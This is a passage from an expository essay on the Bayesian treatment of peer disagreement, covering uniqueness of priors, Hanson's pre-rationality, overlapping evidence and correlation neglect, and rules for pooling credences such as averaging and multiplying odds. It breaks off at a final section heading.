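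They reply to Kelly's example of bold and cautious believers that calling someone's belief rational means being ready to adopt it without sorting through her evidence. You wouldn't do that for a person who took risks of error that you would refuse to take. So if you are willing to call her belief rational, you should be willing to hold it yourself on the same evidence, and White's arguments against having two options then apply to you. This reply depends on their account of what "rational" means. Schoenfield can say that she calls people rational without promising to believe them, and it is hard to see what in ordinary usage would prove her wrong.

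### Known priors in place of shared ones

Pettigrew and Weisberg grant much of this argument but dispute its last step. They note that you can't simply adopt a rational person's credence, since it also matters how her evidence relates to yours. They then consider the case most favourable to the argument, in which the hypotheses concern objective chances, the two sets of evidence don't overlap, and everyone begins by treating all the chances as equally likely. You can then work out the force of a person's evidence directly from her credences. Any other prior that ruled nothing out would work as well, as long as you knew it and could divide it out, so the case doesn't establish uniqueness or single out that prior as the rational one. People therefore need to know each other's priors for the division of labour that Dogramaci and Horowitz describe, but they needn't share them. If everyone did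 adopt a single prior to save trouble, Pettigrew and Weisberg say, it would be a convention, like which side of the road to drive on.

This reply is convincing for people who can state their priors, but most people can't. Your friend may never have considered whether the bakery opens on Mondays until she learned something about it, or she may have forgotten what she used to think. Yet people rely on each other's conclusions every day and hardly ever exchange priors first. Uniqueness seems to have an advantage here, because if rational people must start with the same prior, you can use your own in place of hers, and she only needs to tell you her conclusion.

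Uniqueness gives you less of an advantage than it seems to, because it settles which credence a given body of evidence supports but not what evidence your friend had to begin with. If she grew up in a town where every bakery closed on Mondays, she may have started well below your one in three, and you may both have been rational. You would also need to know that she reasons as she should. Even without Uniqueness, you can often estimate a prior that your friend couldn't state herself, from what she assumes about other shops or how easily she is surprised. Jane reached a range of 78% to 87% from a rough idea of James's prior, which suggests that the estimate doesn't have to be precise. Dogramaci and Horowitz would answer that identical rules would serve you better still. Perhaps they would, but that is a reason to want your friend to reason as you do, and it doesn't make her irrational if she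 reasons differently.

### Where priors come from

Suppose you know your friend's prior, and you know that it differs from yours although you both had the same background evidence. A permissivist may see no problem with this. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that you should ask how each of you came to have your prior.

His example is a pair of astronomers who have the same data and still disagree about whether the universe is open, and so infinite, or closed. Both want to be good Bayesians, so they put the disagreement down to different priors. Say that Anna's prior for an open universe is 70% and Ben's is 30%. Hanson asks us to imagine what Anna would have believed before she knew which prior she was going to get. He calls this her pre-prior, and he proposes a condition, pre-rationality, that connects it with the prior she ended up with. Her prior must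 be what she would get by updating her pre-prior on the fact that nature gave out these particular priors. In symbols, with q for her pre-prior and p for her prior:

q(open | Anna gets p and Ben gets his) = p(open)

The condition has to hold for whatever priors nature might have given out. Anna's pre-prior must put 70% on an open universe given that she got the 70% prior and Ben the 30% one, and 30% given that nature switched them. If she thought the assignment of priors had nothing to do with whether the universe is open, those two figures would have to be equal. They differ, so she can keep her prior only if she believes that her getting it was connected with the facts. If the two assignments were the only possible ones and equally likely, she must believe that she was 7/3 times as likely to get the 70% prior in an open universe as in a closed one. Ben must believe that he was 7/3 times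 as likely to get the 30% prior in a closed universe as in an open one.

Hanson considers a gene for optimism that you and your sister each had an even chance of inheriting from your mother, by separate draws. You would have been no more likely to inherit the gene in a world where optimism was justified, so having it doesn't justify being more optimistic than your sister. Hanson thinks the same holds for attitudes that children copy from the adults around them, since nothing suggests that some children are especially good at copying the accurate ones. Without assuming that people's pre-priors are the same, he concludes that people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors, so those whose priors differ must also disagree about where the priors came from.

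Whether this works depends mostly on pre-rationality. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a commentary on Hanson's paper, fairly calls the argument "not clearly right" but worth careful consideration, since it would strongly support common priors if it succeeded. A critic can reply that our belief in the theory of genetic inheritance itself depends on our priors. Nobody can check all of her starting assumptions without relying on some of them, and a prior with an unflattering history might still be a good one. But Hanson's own comparison makes this reply hard to apply in every case. If you learned that experimenters had altered your brain to make you believe that fleas sing, you would think it irrational to go on believing it. An inherited temperament seems to fall between that case and the assumptions you need in order to reason at all.

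If Hanson is right even about temperament, Jane shouldn't simply strip out James's prior and keep her own. Learning that he started at 50% on the same background information would let her work out his tosses, but it would also give her a reason to reconsider her own 20%. Hanson's argument wouldn't tell her what to change it to.

Economists have usually avoided this problem by assuming a common prior, meaning that all the people in a model begin with the same prior and differ only in what they have learned since. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept this assumption so readily. Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility, on which much of economics rests, derives both probabilities and utilities separately for each person, yet economists let utilities differ from person to person but not prior probabilities.

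One defence of assuming common priors rests on the idea behind uniqueness, that rational people with the same information should believe the same things. Robert Aumann argued on this basis that people who know each other to be rational must have common priors. A more practical defence is that people who live in the same world for long enough will come to agree, whatever they first thought. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, treat this as the usual justification and test it by considering two people with different priors. The defence works if both people know how the signals they observe are related to the truth. If they are even slightly unsure of that, they can remain far apart after seeing the same signals indefinitely. Jane and James would be in this position if they watched the same thousand tosses without being certain how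 often a biased coin lands heads.

Some economists also worry that a model with different priors can explain any behaviour and so explains nothing. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* denies that "anything can happen" without the assumption of a common prior, and looks for what can still be proved. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with experience, because Aumann proved that people with a common prior must have equal credences in a claim if those credences are common knowledge. Open and persistent disagreement among apparently sensible people is therefore evidence that they have different priors or are less sensible than they seem.

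### Judges with rival theories

Lawyers have recently used the idea of peers to debate whose disagreement should move them. Suppose judges must decide whether a statute that reads "No vehicles in the park" covers bicycles. A textualist goes by the ordinary meaning of the words, while an intentionalist goes by what the legislators meant to communicate. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule proposed that judges should give presumptive weight to the votes of all other judges. Baude and Doerfler (2018) argue in *Arguing with Friends* that a judge should give significant weight only to people who share her basic method, whom they call methodological friends. If a fellow textualist reads the statute differently, a textualist learns that her own method may lead to a different answer than she expected. If an intentionalist does, the disagreement is "old news", since she already knew that their methods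 differ.

Part of this has a good Bayesian justification. If you could have predicted that the intentionalist would vote to allow bicycles whether or not that was the law, her vote has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change your credence. The intentionalist and the textualist also disagree about how strong a given piece of evidence is, as jurors may about a suspicious smile. An intentionalist may treat a legislator's speech about noisy motorcars as strong evidence of what the law is, while a textualist may treat it as almost no evidence, so the textualist couldn't simply adopt the intentionalist's likelihood ratio.

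Houghton (2025), in *Resolving Peer Disagreement about the Law*, argues that Baude and Doerfler define peers too narrowly. He says they first require peers to have access to the same evidence, then shift to requiring them to rely on it in the same way. On his account, legal experts are peers if they are comparably rational, have access to the same sources of law, and form their beliefs by inferring what the law is from those sources. Textualists and intentionalists meet these conditions. He compares them to two physicists, one of whom believes in general relativity and the other in quantum mechanics. The physicists treat different facts as important, but nobody would say this stops them from being peers.

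The comparison is less helpful than it seems, because each physicist would accept the other's measurements as evidence, whereas some textualists deny that legislators' intentions bear on the law at all. Houghton's stronger point is a principle he calls Independence, which allows a judge to use only evidence that is not itself in dispute. A textualist who discounts an intentionalist's opinion on the grounds that intentionalism is mistaken is assuming her own side of the argument. Houghton concludes that legal experts should always revise their beliefs to some degree when their peers disagree. Where expert opinion is about evenly split, they should suspend judgement about what the law is, and a judge then has discretion to decide.

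The two sides seem to be answering different questions. One is whether the law allows bicycles if textualism is correct, and here the intentionalist's vote may be no help. The other is whether textualism is correct. Many able lawyers reject it, which is evidence against it, and a judge may have known this for years without taking it into account. If she hasn't, she should be less sure of textualism, and so less sure of the verdicts that depend on it. But she should make that adjustment only once, not each time an intentionalist votes as intentionalists do.

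Judges also give each other less numerical information than Jane and James did. Houghton notes that lawyers rarely say how uncertain they are, and for simplicity he treats every legal expert as having a credence of 1. Conditionalization can't change a credence of 1, because the odds are infinite, so this simplification leaves out the expert's actual degree of uncertainty, which a colleague would need. But judges usually publish their reasons, and a colleague can often learn more from reading those than from a number.

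### Would they agree if they pooled their evidence?

People in a dispute often can't tell whether they have different information or interpret it differently. One test is to ask whether they would agree if they shared all their evidence. If James began at 50% and saw four heads and three tails, he and Jane have seen nine heads and three tails together, which takes Jane from 20% to 55% and James from 50% to 83%. Since they now have the same evidence and both conditionalize, the remaining gap must come from their priors.

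In *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors*, Biesel, McSwiggen and colleagues (2025) represent a person's way of interpreting evidence by an ur-prior, a set of credences from which she gets her present ones by conditionalizing on all her evidence. People interpret evidence in the same way if a single ur-prior would yield the credences of every one of them. Two people pass the test if and only if they have a possible ur-prior in common. (A pair whose evidence leaves no possibility open to both passes automatically.) The paper shows that a group may have no possible ur-prior common to all its members even if every pair passes.

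In their example, three people are trying to identify a metal. The first knows that it is grey, the second that it tarnishes and the third that it is precious. Each has ruled out the metals that don't fit, and has these credences in the ones that remain:

| | Platinum | Iron | Bismuth | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.2 | 0.3 | ruled out | aluminium 0.5 |
| Tarnishes | ruled out | 0.2 | 0.3 | copper 0.5 |
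| Precious | 0.3 | ruled out | 0.2 | gold 0.5 |

Every pair passes. If the first two people pool what they know, only iron is left, and both become certain of it. The second and third would both become certain of bismuth, and the first and third of platinum. Yet no ur-prior fits all three people. Conditionalizing doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of two possibilities that the evidence leaves open, so the first person's credences require an ur-prior in which iron is 1.5 times as probable as platinum. The second person's require bismuth to be 1.5 times as probable as iron, and the third's require platinum to be 1.5 times as probable as bismuth. Together, these ratios would make platinum more than three times as probable as itself, which is impossible.

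A fourth person can reveal the hidden conflict. Suppose she has narrowed the metal down to platinum, iron and bismuth. She would need all three of those ratios at once to pass with each of the others, so she must fail with at least one of them, whatever her credences are.

Biesel and colleagues also prove exactly when passing in pairs guarantees a common ur-prior. Suppose we draw a dot for each person, join two dots if those people have a possibility in common, and fill in the triangle between three dots if all three people share one. In the metals example the triangle is empty, because each pair shares a metal but no metal is open to all three. Roughly, passing in pairs guarantees a common ur-prior whenever the drawing has no hole of this kind. If there is such a hole, some set of credences with that pattern of overlaps will pass in pairs and still have no common ur-prior. If all three people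 also thought silver possible, the triangle would be filled in, and passing in pairs would guarantee a common ur-prior.

Checking pairs is enough if everyone's evidence is true and nobody has given the truth a credence of zero, because the actual metal is then a possibility for all of them. No metal in the example is grey, is precious and tarnishes, so at least one of the three people has been misinformed. Passing the test shows only that two people could have started from the same prior, not that they did. The first two people agree on iron only because their combined evidence rules out everything else, and they would have agreed on it from almost any priors.

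## When the two bodies of evidence overlap

People who share a prior and update correctly still need to know how much of their evidence is the same before they can use each other's credences. Jane could add James's tosses to her own because he made them separately. If they had watched the same tosses, she would have learned nothing from his credence. To isolate the effect of overlap, suppose from here on that you and the other person started with the same prior and both updated correctly.

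In an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg, recent polls have made you 70% confident that most voters favour Party X, and you meet someone you know to be rational who is 80% confident. If she has seen your polls and others, you should move to 80%. If her polls are entirely separate from yours, they say, you should end up above 80%, since together you have more data supporting the same conclusion. With an even prior, multiplying your odds of 7 to 3 by her odds of 4 to 1 gives 28 to 3, or about 90%.

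Your evidence might instead include hers. Your 70% then already takes into account the evidence behind her 80%, along with evidence she lacks that lowered your credence, so you should stay at 70%. Or you may both have read the same newspaper poll, and each seen one poll the other missed. You should then use all three polls but count the newspaper's only once.

| How the evidence relates | What to do | Your 70% becomes |
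|---|---|---|
| Hers includes yours | Adopt her credence | 80% |
| Yours includes hers | Keep your own | 70% |
| Entirely separate | Multiply the likelihood ratios | 90% |
| Partly the same | Multiply, counting the shared part once | 86%, if the shared poll alone supports 60% |

One formula covers every row:

your new odds = your odds × her odds ÷ the odds that the shared evidence alone supports

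Your odds and hers each include the prior and the shared evidence, so multiplying them counts both twice, and the division removes the extra copy. If her evidence includes yours, all your evidence is shared, so your odds cancel, leaving hers. If you share no evidence, the divisor is the prior odds, as it was for Jane and James. The formula requires the unshared parts to be independent given the shared evidence and whether the claim is true.

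Polls don't quite meet that condition, because the results of two polls of the same voters depend on how far ahead a party is, as well as on whether it is ahead. Suppose you and the other person both began by treating every level of support for Party X as equally likely. If your polls were the same size, the combined data would warrant a credence of about 83%. If your poll were ten times the size of hers, the combined data would warrant about 77%, which is less than her 80%. The 90% would be exactly right if only two levels of support were possible, such as 48% and 52%. So even with separate polls, Pettigrew and Weisberg's advice to go above 80% holds for polls of similar size but not for all polls.

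### Five tosses in common

The coin from the earlier example has a 20% prior probability of being biased and lands heads 75% of the time if it is. Suppose Jane and James watch five tosses together and see four heads and a tail, which raises both their credences that it is biased to 39%. Each then tosses the coin five more times in private. Jane gets five heads and announces 83%, and James gets four heads and a tail and announces 62%.

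Jane and James have seen fifteen tosses between them. The likelihood ratio is 2.53 for the shared tosses, 7.59 for Jane's private ones and 2.53 for James's. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by all three ratios gives odds of about 12 to 1, or a probability of about 92%.

If Jane forgets that they watched the first five tosses together, she will treat James's opinion as resting on ten new tosses. She will multiply her odds of 4.8 by his odds of 1.6, divide by the prior odds of 0.25 and get about 31 to 1, or 97%. She should instead divide by 0.63, the odds that correspond to 39%. Because of this error, she will think there is a 3% chance that the coin is fair when she should think there is an 8% chance.

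With a larger overlap, the error can change the direction in which she moves. Jane has seen nine heads in ten tosses and James eight in ten, and they would announce 83% and 62% however many of those tosses they had watched together. Here are three of the possibilities:

| Tosses seen in common | Credence those tosses alone support | Jane's 83% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 97% |
| Five (four heads) | 39% | 92% |
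| Nine (eight heads) | 76% | 71% |

In the last row, the only toss James saw without Jane was a tail, so she should lower her credence.

The middle column is the break-even point for James's announcement, which is 20% when he and Jane share only their prior and rises as they share more evidence for bias. Suppose a third person saw only the shared tosses and announces the credence they support. The more confident she is, the less confident Jane should be after hearing all three numbers. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, credit the economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin with showing that rational people often have to "anti-imitate" others in this way to subtract a common source.

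A listener who hears only a peer's credence can't tell whether their evidence overlaps. *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Ahmed, who has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses, and Beatrice, who has seen 3 in 10. Both put the chance of heads on the next toss at 30%. Their combined evidence is 33 heads in 110 tosses if they watched no tosses in common, but only 30 in 100 if Beatrice's ten were among Ahmed's hundred.

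Suppose two people have each seen three heads in ten tosses of the same coin. Their joint estimate is 30% whether they watched the same ten tosses or different ones, but the overlap affects how firmly they should hold that estimate, which Babic and colleagues call its resilience. If the next ten tosses all land heads, they should estimate 65% if they had watched the same ten (13 heads in 20) and 53% if they had watched different ones (16 in 30). People who overlook an overlap will therefore change their minds too slowly when new evidence arrives.

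Babic and colleagues recommend combining all the evidence, counting each piece once, and only then working out a credence. Two doctors can do this by comparing notes when both have taken a patient's temperature and one also has clinical results while the other has molecular results. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that a forecaster can't follow this method if she has only two analysts' predictions and doesn't know what evidence they rest on, though it can still serve as a benchmark for which combinations are reasonable. The forecaster could handle the unknown overlap as Jane handled James's unknown prior, by averaging over the possibilities.

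### Groups with fewer voices than members

The same mistake grows quickly with the number of people. Suppose you and ten colleagues all began at 50% on a claim, and each colleague now tells you that they are 80% confident in it. If they had ten separate pieces of evidence, you should be almost certain, since ten ratios of 4 multiply to about a million, but if they all read one article and know nothing else, you should be at 80%. Wittgenstein imagined a man who buys a second copy of his newspaper to check a story he doubts. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which weighs evidence about whether AI systems are conscious, cites him as a warning about its own indicators, which it treats as independent although many have a common cause.

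Most groups fall between ten sources and one. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on the false positives that generative AI produces in science, uses a standard statistical model to say how many separate observations a correlated set is worth. If n observations measure the same thing, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ϱ, the effective number is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ϱ)

With a correlation of 0.2, fourteen observations carry less information than four independent ones, and no number of them carries more than five independent ones would. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is two. A person's opinion is rarely as simple as a measurement with a known error, but the formula shows why adding more people from the same circle soon helps very little.

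Agreement in such a group is also weaker evidence than it looks. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations of panels of fourteen advisers, each of whom is right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all fourteen would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 in the model that generates their answers, that happened about once in 2,000 questions, and with a correlation of 0.5 it happened in about 1.5% of them. Correlation also made splits with at least two advisers on each side less common, from about 95% of questions for independent advisers to 63% at a correlation of 0.5.

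People can also come to share evidence by talking. Suppose three friends begin at 50% about the bakery, and each finds a separate piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, so that each is at 67%. They meet, combine their evidence correctly, and reach 89%. You also began at 50%, and you meet them one at a time and hear "89%" three times. You should adopt 89% after hearing the first and ignore the others, because each friend's credence already includes what the other two found. Multiplying would take you to 99.8%. If you had spoken to them before they met and heard "67%" three times, multiplying would have been right.

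### Independent impressions

The three friends could have spared you this mistake by telling you what they thought before they heard from each other. Some people now report this separately as their "independent impression", as opposed to their "all-things-considered belief", which also takes account of what other people think.

The practice grew out of a 2008 discussion on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. According to *Independent impression*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, a commenter named Rolf Nelson complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before she factored in the opinions of others. In *Naming beliefs*, Finney (2008) suggested that such opinions are arguably more helpful to know, even for people who generally side with the majority. He asked readers for a name, and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "independent impression". In 2009, Salamon and Rayhawk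 wrote in *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice* that separating impressions from beliefs could prevent circular evidence while still letting people learn from each other. Evidence is circular if, for example, you raise your credence because your friend is confident, and she later takes your new credence as support for her own.

Salamon and Rayhawk defined an impression as one based only on evidence you have verified yourself. Robin Hanson replied that evidence comes in many degrees of indirectness. If he has just looked something up in an encyclopedia, and someone else vaguely remembers looking it up long ago, he asked, is that an impression or a belief? An independent impression leaves out other people's opinions, but two people who have read the same encyclopedia entry will have impressions based on the same evidence. Jane's 83% and James's 62% were both independent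 impressions, but treating them as separate led to the wrong answer because Jane and James had watched the first five tosses together. They would have had to mention that too.

The wiki entry reports that few people used the distinction until about 2017, when Gregory Lewis, among others, drew an equivalent one between his credence by his own lights and his credence all things considered. Michael Aird's post *Independent impressions* (2021) recommends reporting one's own impression and acting on one's all-things-considered credence. One reader answered that people choosing research topics and careers might do better to act on their own impressions. If everyone acts on the same combined view, too many will prepare for the scenario it ranks as most likely, whereas people acting on their own impressions will spread out. This is a good point about dividing up work, but it doesn't give anyone a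 reason to be more confident that her impression is true.

### Do people notice the overlap?

In Enke and Zimmermann's experiment at the University of Bonn, participants guessed how many items an imaginary container held, and earned more for closer guesses. Four computers, A to D, each produced an estimate that was right on average. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and messages from three intermediaries, who reported the average of A's estimate and B's, of A's and C's, and of A's and D's. The two groups had the same information, because anyone who knew A's estimate could calculate the other three from the messages.

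In one task the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, with an average of 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Someone who simply averaged these would answer 9.88, which is higher than 7.75 because A's estimate of 12 enters all four numbers. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The container held 10 items, so in this task the people who neglected the overlap came closer to the truth. Over ten tasks, though, the second group earned about €2.70 less than the first, almost half of what participants earned on average for accuracy.

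Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0 (corrected fully for the overlap) to 1 (ignored it). The median score was 0.68 in the group with overlapping messages and 0.05 in the group without them, with 47 people in each. When they tripled the payments for 94 new participants, people spent longer on the tasks, but the medians barely changed, at 0.65 and 0.02. Scores clustered around 0 and 1, so the medians obscure a split between people who corrected for the overlap and people who ignored it.

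The size of the effect is uncertain. Enke and Zimmermann repeated the experiment with 96 people, changing several details and giving everyone a prior, and the median score with overlapping messages was 0.39. In another version, 46 people could read the instructions at their own pace, and the median was 0.24. Enke and Zimmermann ran these repeats themselves, so they are not fully independent evidence. Other researchers' work on related questions has had mixed results. Enke and Zimmermann list four experiments on how opinions spread through networks that often found signs of the same neglect, and three that fit it less well. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites Agarwal and colleagues (2023) among the later evidence that people treat overlapping sources as separate.

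The mistake doesn't seem to come from weak arithmetic. The neglect disappeared with two computers and one intermediary, although this was an easy test because the intermediary's message was the right answer. The neglect came back when Enke and Zimmermann added two more intermediaries but no computers, even though the right answer was still among the messages and the sums were no harder. The median score was 0.02 in another version, where each participant did some tasks with overlapping messages and some without, and the instructions told them to watch which kind they were facing.

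All these participants received detailed instructions on which computers each intermediary drew on, and had to pass a test on them before starting. Someone who hears a few friends' credences usually doesn't know their sources unless she asks, so neglect may well be more common in conversation than it was in the laboratory.

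## Averaging, multiplying and other rules for combining credences

The calculations so far required Jane to know James's prior and which tosses they had both watched, but someone who hears a bare credence usually knows neither. Such a listener could still conditionalize on the announcement, but she would need a view in advance about how likely every possible announcement was. Easwaran and colleagues count the credences this requires in a small case. If you and a friend are considering two claims, there are four possibilities. Even if your friend's credences come only in multiples of a quarter, she can spread them over the four possibilities in 35 ways, so you need credences over 140 combinations of facts and opinions. With two friends whose credences come in multiples of a tenth, you need credences over more than 300,000 combinations.

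Philosophers and statisticians have therefore looked for simple formulas that need only the announced credences. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) survey several and conclude that none suits every purpose. They describe three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. The average, 50%, is a reasonable summary of their opinions for a policymaker. But if you want to revise your own opinion after hearing theirs, the result also has to fit the evidence behind the three numbers, which is harder.

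### Averaging

Linear averaging is the simplest formula, and many philosophers have taken it for granted. Suppose your credence is 30% and you meet two peers, one at 50% and one at 80%. If you meet the 50% peer first and average each time, you go to 40% and then to 60%. If you meet the 80% peer first, you go to 55% and then to 52.5%. If you meet them together and average all three numbers, you end at 53.3%. Gardiner, in *The Commutativity of Evidence*, objects that the order in which you acquire evidence shouldn't affect what it is reasonable to believe. Stewart Cohen has suggested averaging over all the peers you have met so far. You would then have to remember how many people had contributed to each of your opinions.

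Another problem with averaging is that the result can depend on whether people average before or after they see new evidence. Wilson (2009), in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, compares this to a shop that takes both $5 and 20% off a $100 tree. The customer pays $75 if the shop applies the percentage first, and $76 if it applies the $5 first. In his example about credences, two people know that a coin is either fair or certain to land heads. One is 80% confident that it always lands heads, and the other is 20% confident. If they average first, both go to 50%, and then to 67% after seeing the coin land heads. If they see the head first, they go to 89% and 33%, which average to 61%. The gap grows with the disagreement. People who start at 99% and 1% and see the head first end at about 51%, rather than 67%.

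A shop can choose an order, but Wilson points out that people sometimes learn a peer's credence and new evidence at the same time. Suppose two people are asked how likely it is that they disagree about more than one thing, and one says 10% and the other 90%. They have discovered one disagreement, which should make both of them more confident that there are others. The averaging rule doesn't specify whether they should make that adjustment before or after they average.

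In Jehle and Fitelson (2009), *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, the example involves two claims, p and q:

| | Both true | Only p | Only q | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| The other | 55% | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| Average | 32.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

If both people learn that p is true before they average, their credences in q fall from 40% and 70% to 33% and 69%, which average to 51%. If they average first and then learn p, their shared credence rises from 55% to 59%. Both had thought that p counted slightly against q, but after averaging they both think it counts in favour. Jehle and Fitelson also consider a looser rule, under which people need only come close to the average. In this example, people can follow that rule and respect conditionalization only if "close" allows a gap of more than six percentage points.

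The same thing happens with two coins. Easwaran and colleagues imagine that one person gives each coin a 1/3 chance of heads, another gives each a 2/3 chance, and both consider the tosses independent. Averaging their credences gives 5/18 for two heads, 5/18 for two tails, and 4/18 for each mixed result. If they adopt these averages and the first coin lands heads, their credence that the second will too rises from 1/2 to 5/9, although both had thought the first toss irrelevant. Carl Wagner replied to a similar case that people should obviously average the chances of heads and then calculate the other probabilities from those. Easwaran and colleagues agree that this is sometimes the right approach, but they don't see how the averaging rule could determine when to use it.

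The 5/9 makes sense if you think one of these two people has the chances right and you have no idea which. A head on the first toss is then evidence for the person who thought heads more likely, so you should lean towards her view about the second toss. Averaging therefore suits a choice between rival theories, but not a case where each person holds a different part of the evidence.

Christensen's doctor, who was 97% confident about a dosage when her colleague said 96%, should become more confident, because the colleague's calculation is separate evidence. Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner thought a combining rule should leave people's credences unchanged when they already agree. Easwaran and colleagues reply that a peer's agreement could then never count as evidence. In their example, you and a friend watch a horse race, and each of you is 80% confident that horse A won. If your friend is more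 likely to say "80%" when A has won than when it has lost, hearing her say it should make you more confident, whatever your credence was before.

### Two people you would defer to

Averaging also conflicts with deference. Dawid and co-authors (1995), cited by Easwaran and colleagues, showed that if you would adopt either of two experts' credences on hearing it alone, you cannot also plan to average the two credences when you hear both, unless you are certain that they will never differ.

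To see why, suppose the first expert says 80%, and you defer and go to 80%. Your credence now has to equal the average of the credences you might hold after hearing the second expert, weighted by how likely you think each is, because if you expected to end up lower on average, you should be lower already. You plan to end up halfway between 80% and the second expert's number, so you must expect her number to be 80% on average. The same reasoning applies to any other number, and with the experts swapped.

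Suppose the highest credence either expert might announce is 95%. Whenever one of them announces it, the other's credence must be 95% on average. Since she never goes higher, she must announce exactly 95% every time. With those cases excluded, the same argument applies to the next highest credence, and so on down to the lowest, so the two experts always agree. The same is true with unequal weights, as long as they are fixed and both are positive.

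Multiplying avoids this problem. In the earlier example, two experts who share your prior of 70% each report 80% after seeing separate evidence. You move to 80% after hearing one and to about 87% after hearing both, which is higher than any average could be. To see that this is consistent, suppose each expert was bound to report either 80% or 50%. After the first reports 80%, you should think there is about a 70% chance that the second will also report 80%, raising you to 87%, and a 30% chance that she will report 50%, lowering you to 63%. Weighted by their chances, these outcomes average to your current 80%. You should expect the second expert's report to be about 71% on average, much closer to the prior than to the first expert's report.

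### Multiplying

As before, multiplicative pooling means multiplying your odds by your peer's. If your credence is p and hers is q, you both move to

pq ÷ (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

George Boole published the formula in 1857, in work on testimony. With more peers, you multiply all the odds, so credences of 30%, 50% and 80% combine to 63% in any order. Multiplying the doctor's odds of about 32 to 1 by her colleague's 24 to 1 gives nearly 800 to 1, or a credence of 99.9%.

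Multiplying your odds by your peer's gives the same answer as conditionalizing on her announcement if your expectations about her meet one condition. For each credence she might announce, the probability that she announces it if the claim is true, divided by the probability that she announces it if the claim is false, must equal her odds. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of a peer who rounds her credence to the nearest tenth. Suppose you think that if the claim is true, the probability that she says 10% is 1/55, that she says 20% is 2/55, and so on up to 10/55 for 100%. If the claim is false, the probabilities are reversed, from 10/55 for 0% down to 1/55 for 90%. An announcement of 80% is then four times as likely if the claim is true (8/55) as if it is false (2/55), and her odds are also 4 to 1. You don't need to believe these exact figures, as long as the ratios are the same. You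 might, for example, think that she is cautious and nearly always says something close to 50%. If you have several peers, their announcements must also be independent given whether the claim is true.

When two people's credences add up to 100%, such as 20% and 80%, multiplying and averaging both give 50%. Easwaran and colleagues suspect that philosophers came to see averaging as the natural way to treat peers equally because they mostly discussed cases like this. Multiplying also treats peers equally, since swapping the two credences doesn't change the result.

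Averaging and multiplying give very different results for juries. Suppose each juror is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. When you multiply, each vote for a claim cancels a vote against it, so only the margin matters, and a 10–0 vote is as strong as a vote of 1,010 to 1,000. Averaging would put you at 80% after the 10–0 vote and barely above 50% after the other. Easwaran and colleagues say that multiplying is correct on these assumptions, though they expect many people to find the 10–0 vote more convincing. That reaction is reasonable in practice, because independent jurors who were right 80% of the time would almost never split as evenly as 1,010 to 1,000, so such a vote is strong evidence that the assumptions are false.

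### Where multiplying goes wrong

Multiplying odds without an adjustment sets the break-even point at 50%, so a peer's credence above 50% raises yours and one below 50% lowers it. In the earlier example, this led to a credence of 99.7% that Saturday would be sunny in Southern California, when the evidence supported 95%.

The result of multiplying also depends on how you divide up the options. Suppose you have no idea when Bob's birthday is, so you give each day a credence of 1/365, and Alice tells you that she gives 50% to 8 April and 50% to 9 April. If you consider only whether it is 8 April or not, her 50% leaves your credence at 1/365. If you multiply over all 365 days, your credence in 8 April rises to 50%.

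Multiplying can also go wrong when the options are divided too finely. In another example from Easwaran and colleagues, you and the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who once wrote that he could not tell a beech from an elm, see a distant tree that must be a beech, an elm, a fir or a spruce. Your credences, in that order, are 60%, 10%, 10% and 20%, and his are 30%, 30%, 30% and 10%. You doubt that he can tell firs from spruces either, but he can surely tell a broadleaved tree from a conifer. You should therefore multiply only your credences on that question, where you are at 70% for broadleaved and he is at 60%. This gives 78% for broadleaved, which you divide between beech and elm in the same proportions as before. You divide the remaining 22% between fir and spruce in the same way, so spruce falls from 20% to 15%. If you had multiplied over all four species, spruce would have fallen to 8%, mostly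 because Putnam favoured fir over spruce, a distinction you doubt he can make.

Multiplying also has a version of Wilson's coin problem. If his two people multiply their credences before the toss, they get 50%, and seeing the head raises that to 67%. If they both see the head first, their credences are 89% and 33%, and multiplying gives 80% because it counts the head twice. They can correct this by dividing the combined odds by the odds that the shared evidence supports on its own, here 2 to 1, which gives 67% again.

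Easwaran and colleagues suggest a rougher correction for peers whose opinions partly depend on each other. If five peers are worth only three independent ones, you raise each peer's odds to the power 3/5 before multiplying. In the bakery example, three friends talked among themselves and then each told you 89%. With a power of 1/3 on each, you correctly reach 89% instead of 99.8%. You can also use a power above 1 for someone you particularly respect, but then, oddly, you treat her evidence as stronger than she does. For example, if you are at 50% and give a power of 2 to a peer who says 80%, you go to 94%. Easwaran and colleagues leave open whether any simple formula works for correlated peers in general.

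### Requiring that the order doesn't matter

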